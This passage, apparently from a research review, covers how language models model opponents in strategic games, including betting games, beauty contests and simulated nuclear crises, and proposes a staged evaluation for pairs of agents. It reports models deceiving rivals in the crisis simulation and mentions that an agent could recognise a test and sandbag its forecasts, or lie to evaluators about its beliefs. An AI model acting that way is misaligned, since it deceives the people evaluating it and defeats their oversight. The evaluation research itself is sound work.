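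The prompt may have helped simply by making Gemini less predictable. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking generally earned more. Without the prompt, two other models, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1, shirked at least 95% of the time, a pattern that an adaptive employer can easily exploit.

Sohail and colleagues also concluded that GPT-5 was more accurate than people at identifying how deeply its opponents reasoned. This doesn't necessarily contradict GPT-5.4's poor belief reports, because GPT-5 never had to report a belief. Instead, the researchers fitted a mathematical model of decision-making to its choices and calculated which beliefs would best explain them. Telling three levels of reasoning apart over 40 rounds is also easier than stating an opponent's exact expectation after fewer than ten.

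The evidence from the fitted model has gaps. In nearly half the rounds, it didn't assign any level a probability above 50%, and the researchers left those rounds out of their main test of whether players had adapted correctly. Players that adapted correctly more often didn't earn significantly more. The language models also had no time limit and could see the last ten rounds, while people had three seconds to choose and no record of earlier rounds to look at.

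### Games that need no model of the rival

Strategic games don't always test opponent modelling. *GenStrat* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used a computer to generate 50 new two-player betting games, so that no model could have memorised how to play them. Twelve language models played 40,412 matches. GPT-6 Astra came first, although its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error.

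Each match was a single deal. The models knew nothing about their opponents and remembered no earlier deals. In 27 games small enough to solve exactly, five leading models broke even against an equilibrium strategy, which is the best result anyone can expect. An agent can do this by understanding the game, whoever its opponent is.

The researchers also had a language model score 9,778 samples of the players' reasoning. In games where private information or planning ahead mattered most, players that reasoned more about these things won more. The researchers found no such link for reasoning about the opponent. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that a single deal gives players little chance to adapt to an opponent, so this result doesn't show that opponent modelling is useless in longer contests.

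They then replaced the opponent with a program and either described its strategy to the player or kept it hidden. Knowing the strategy raised the player's winnings by an average of 0.72 chips per game (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). In five games they could solve exactly, the researchers scored each player from 0% for the worst possible response to the program to 100% for the best. The scores are estimates, so they can slightly exceed 100%.

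| Model | Strategy hidden | Strategy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 102% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 101% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 53% |

This fits the result with supplied beliefs. GPT-5.4 uses information about an opponent well when given it directly, but Llama didn't benefit from such information in these five games.

Some guessing games don't require a model of the rival either. In one version, two players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two thirds of their average wins. If they pick 10 and 60, the average is 35 and the target is about 23, so 10 wins. The lower number always wins, so picking 0 is best whatever the other player does. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) compared two Claude models' guesses in this game with those of 298 people. Among the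 people, only 12% of the students and 38% of the experts had picked 0. The models scored better when their guesses were closer to people's, so a model could do well on this test by making the same mistakes people do.

With many players, the best guess depends on what the others will pick, but a guess alone doesn't reveal what the player expected. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) replicates an earlier experiment in which researchers studied players' messages to their teammates as well as their guesses. Players in the replication chose lower numbers than those in the original, but the two groups' beliefs about how a naive player would guess were statistically indistinguishable. *Belief-Desire-Intention Dynamics in Language Models via the p-Beauty Contest* (Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi, 2026) similarly reports that asking language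 models about their beliefs and intentions exposed inconsistencies that their guesses didn't show.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested models in a much richer setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match.

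Payne reports that the models reasoned about each other's beliefs and tried to deceive each other. Their win rates are weak evidence of how well they did this. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. When the two played each other, Claude won 3–0 without deadlines and lost 0–3 with them. These are very few games, and the result clearly depended on more than how well each side understood the other.

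The design does allow better tests. Each model committed to a forecast before it saw the other's move, so a researcher can score forecasts separately from wins. The game also occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. A researcher can check whether the opponent recognised the move as an accident.

The models also wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, but stated reasons aren't always the real ones. Xie and colleagues found a clear example in an untrained Qwen2.5-7B playing as the seeker. In all 1,000 decisions, it played the move it had just called best, but that move was the right response to its own prediction in only 394.

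### A test for a pair of agents

Based on these experiments, an evaluator could test two agents that will later face each other by putting each through the same five stages.

1. **Known opponents.** The agent plays programs whose beliefs and rules the evaluator can read. Some should have only simple habits, to show how much the agent can win without tracking beliefs.
2. **Fixed histories.** The agent sees records of finished games and reports what the opponent believes and will do next. Some pairs of records should show an opponent that has chosen heads equally often but now expects different things. An agent that only counts heads will give the same forecast for both. The evaluator should ask each question several times, since answers can vary.
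3. **Altered information.** The agent makes the same decisions with no supplied belief, with the opponent's true belief and with a belief from another match. If it chooses better with the true belief than with the wrong one, it is using the content.
4. **Unfamiliar opponents.** The agent meets opponents and games it hasn't practised on. Qwen2.5-7B, after its training on good moves, averaged +1.9 per match as the seeker against GPT-5.4 but −14.7 as the hider.
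5. **Live play.** The two agents play each other. Before each move, each gives the evaluator a sealed forecast of the other's choice. The forecasts have to stay sealed until both have moved, because a rival that saw one could do the opposite.

The live stage needs many rounds. In hide-and-seek, luck alone gives the average score over 20 matches of 50 rounds a 95% margin of error of about 3 points per match. An agent that wins 52% of rounds gains only 2 points per match, so it would be hard to distinguish from an average player. Detecting a 51% win rate would take about 190 matches.

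Even a very long contest between equals may not show whether either models the other. Two agents that model each other perfectly may end up choosing at random, and their scores and sealed forecasts would then be no better on average than those of two agents that toss coins.

An agent may also recognise the test and hide its ability, which it can easily do by making bad forecasts on purpose. Good scores are more trustworthy than bad ones because an agent can't keep making good forecasts without some way of predicting its rival.

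### When nobody has the answer key

The first three stages require someone to know what the opponent believes. If the opponent is a k-ToM agent, the researcher can look up the number that represents its belief. An evaluator could ask a superhuman agent what it believes, but the agent has reasons to lie to anyone who might pass the answer on, and its report might be inaccurate even if it tried to be honest.

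Probes don't solve this problem, because researchers train them on cases where they already know the right answer. That is possible in poker, where the dealer knows every card, but no one has a similar record of what one superintelligence thinks another is planning.

A human evaluator may also be unable to work out which action was best, and therefore whether the agent used its beliefs well. Shadarevian and colleagues' hardest card games were already too large to solve exactly on one machine, so the researchers could rank players of those games only by having them play each other. More computing power would raise that limit, but a contest between two superintelligent rivals would be far larger than any card game. Programs that humans can fully understand are also much simpler than a superhuman rival, so an agent could model all of them correctly and still fail against its equal.

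A person can still compare a sealed forecast with what happened, without understanding how either agent reached its decision, if the event is easy to observe, such as whether the rival moves its data to another site within a week. Evaluators can also plant secrets and test whether an agent infers them. For example, they could run the lottery in the two-table game themselves, ask the column player after each round how likely Table A is, and check over many games whether its answers are calibrated. This would measure how well one superhuman agent infers planted secrets that another knows, but not whether it can discover goals or plans that its rival developed on its own.
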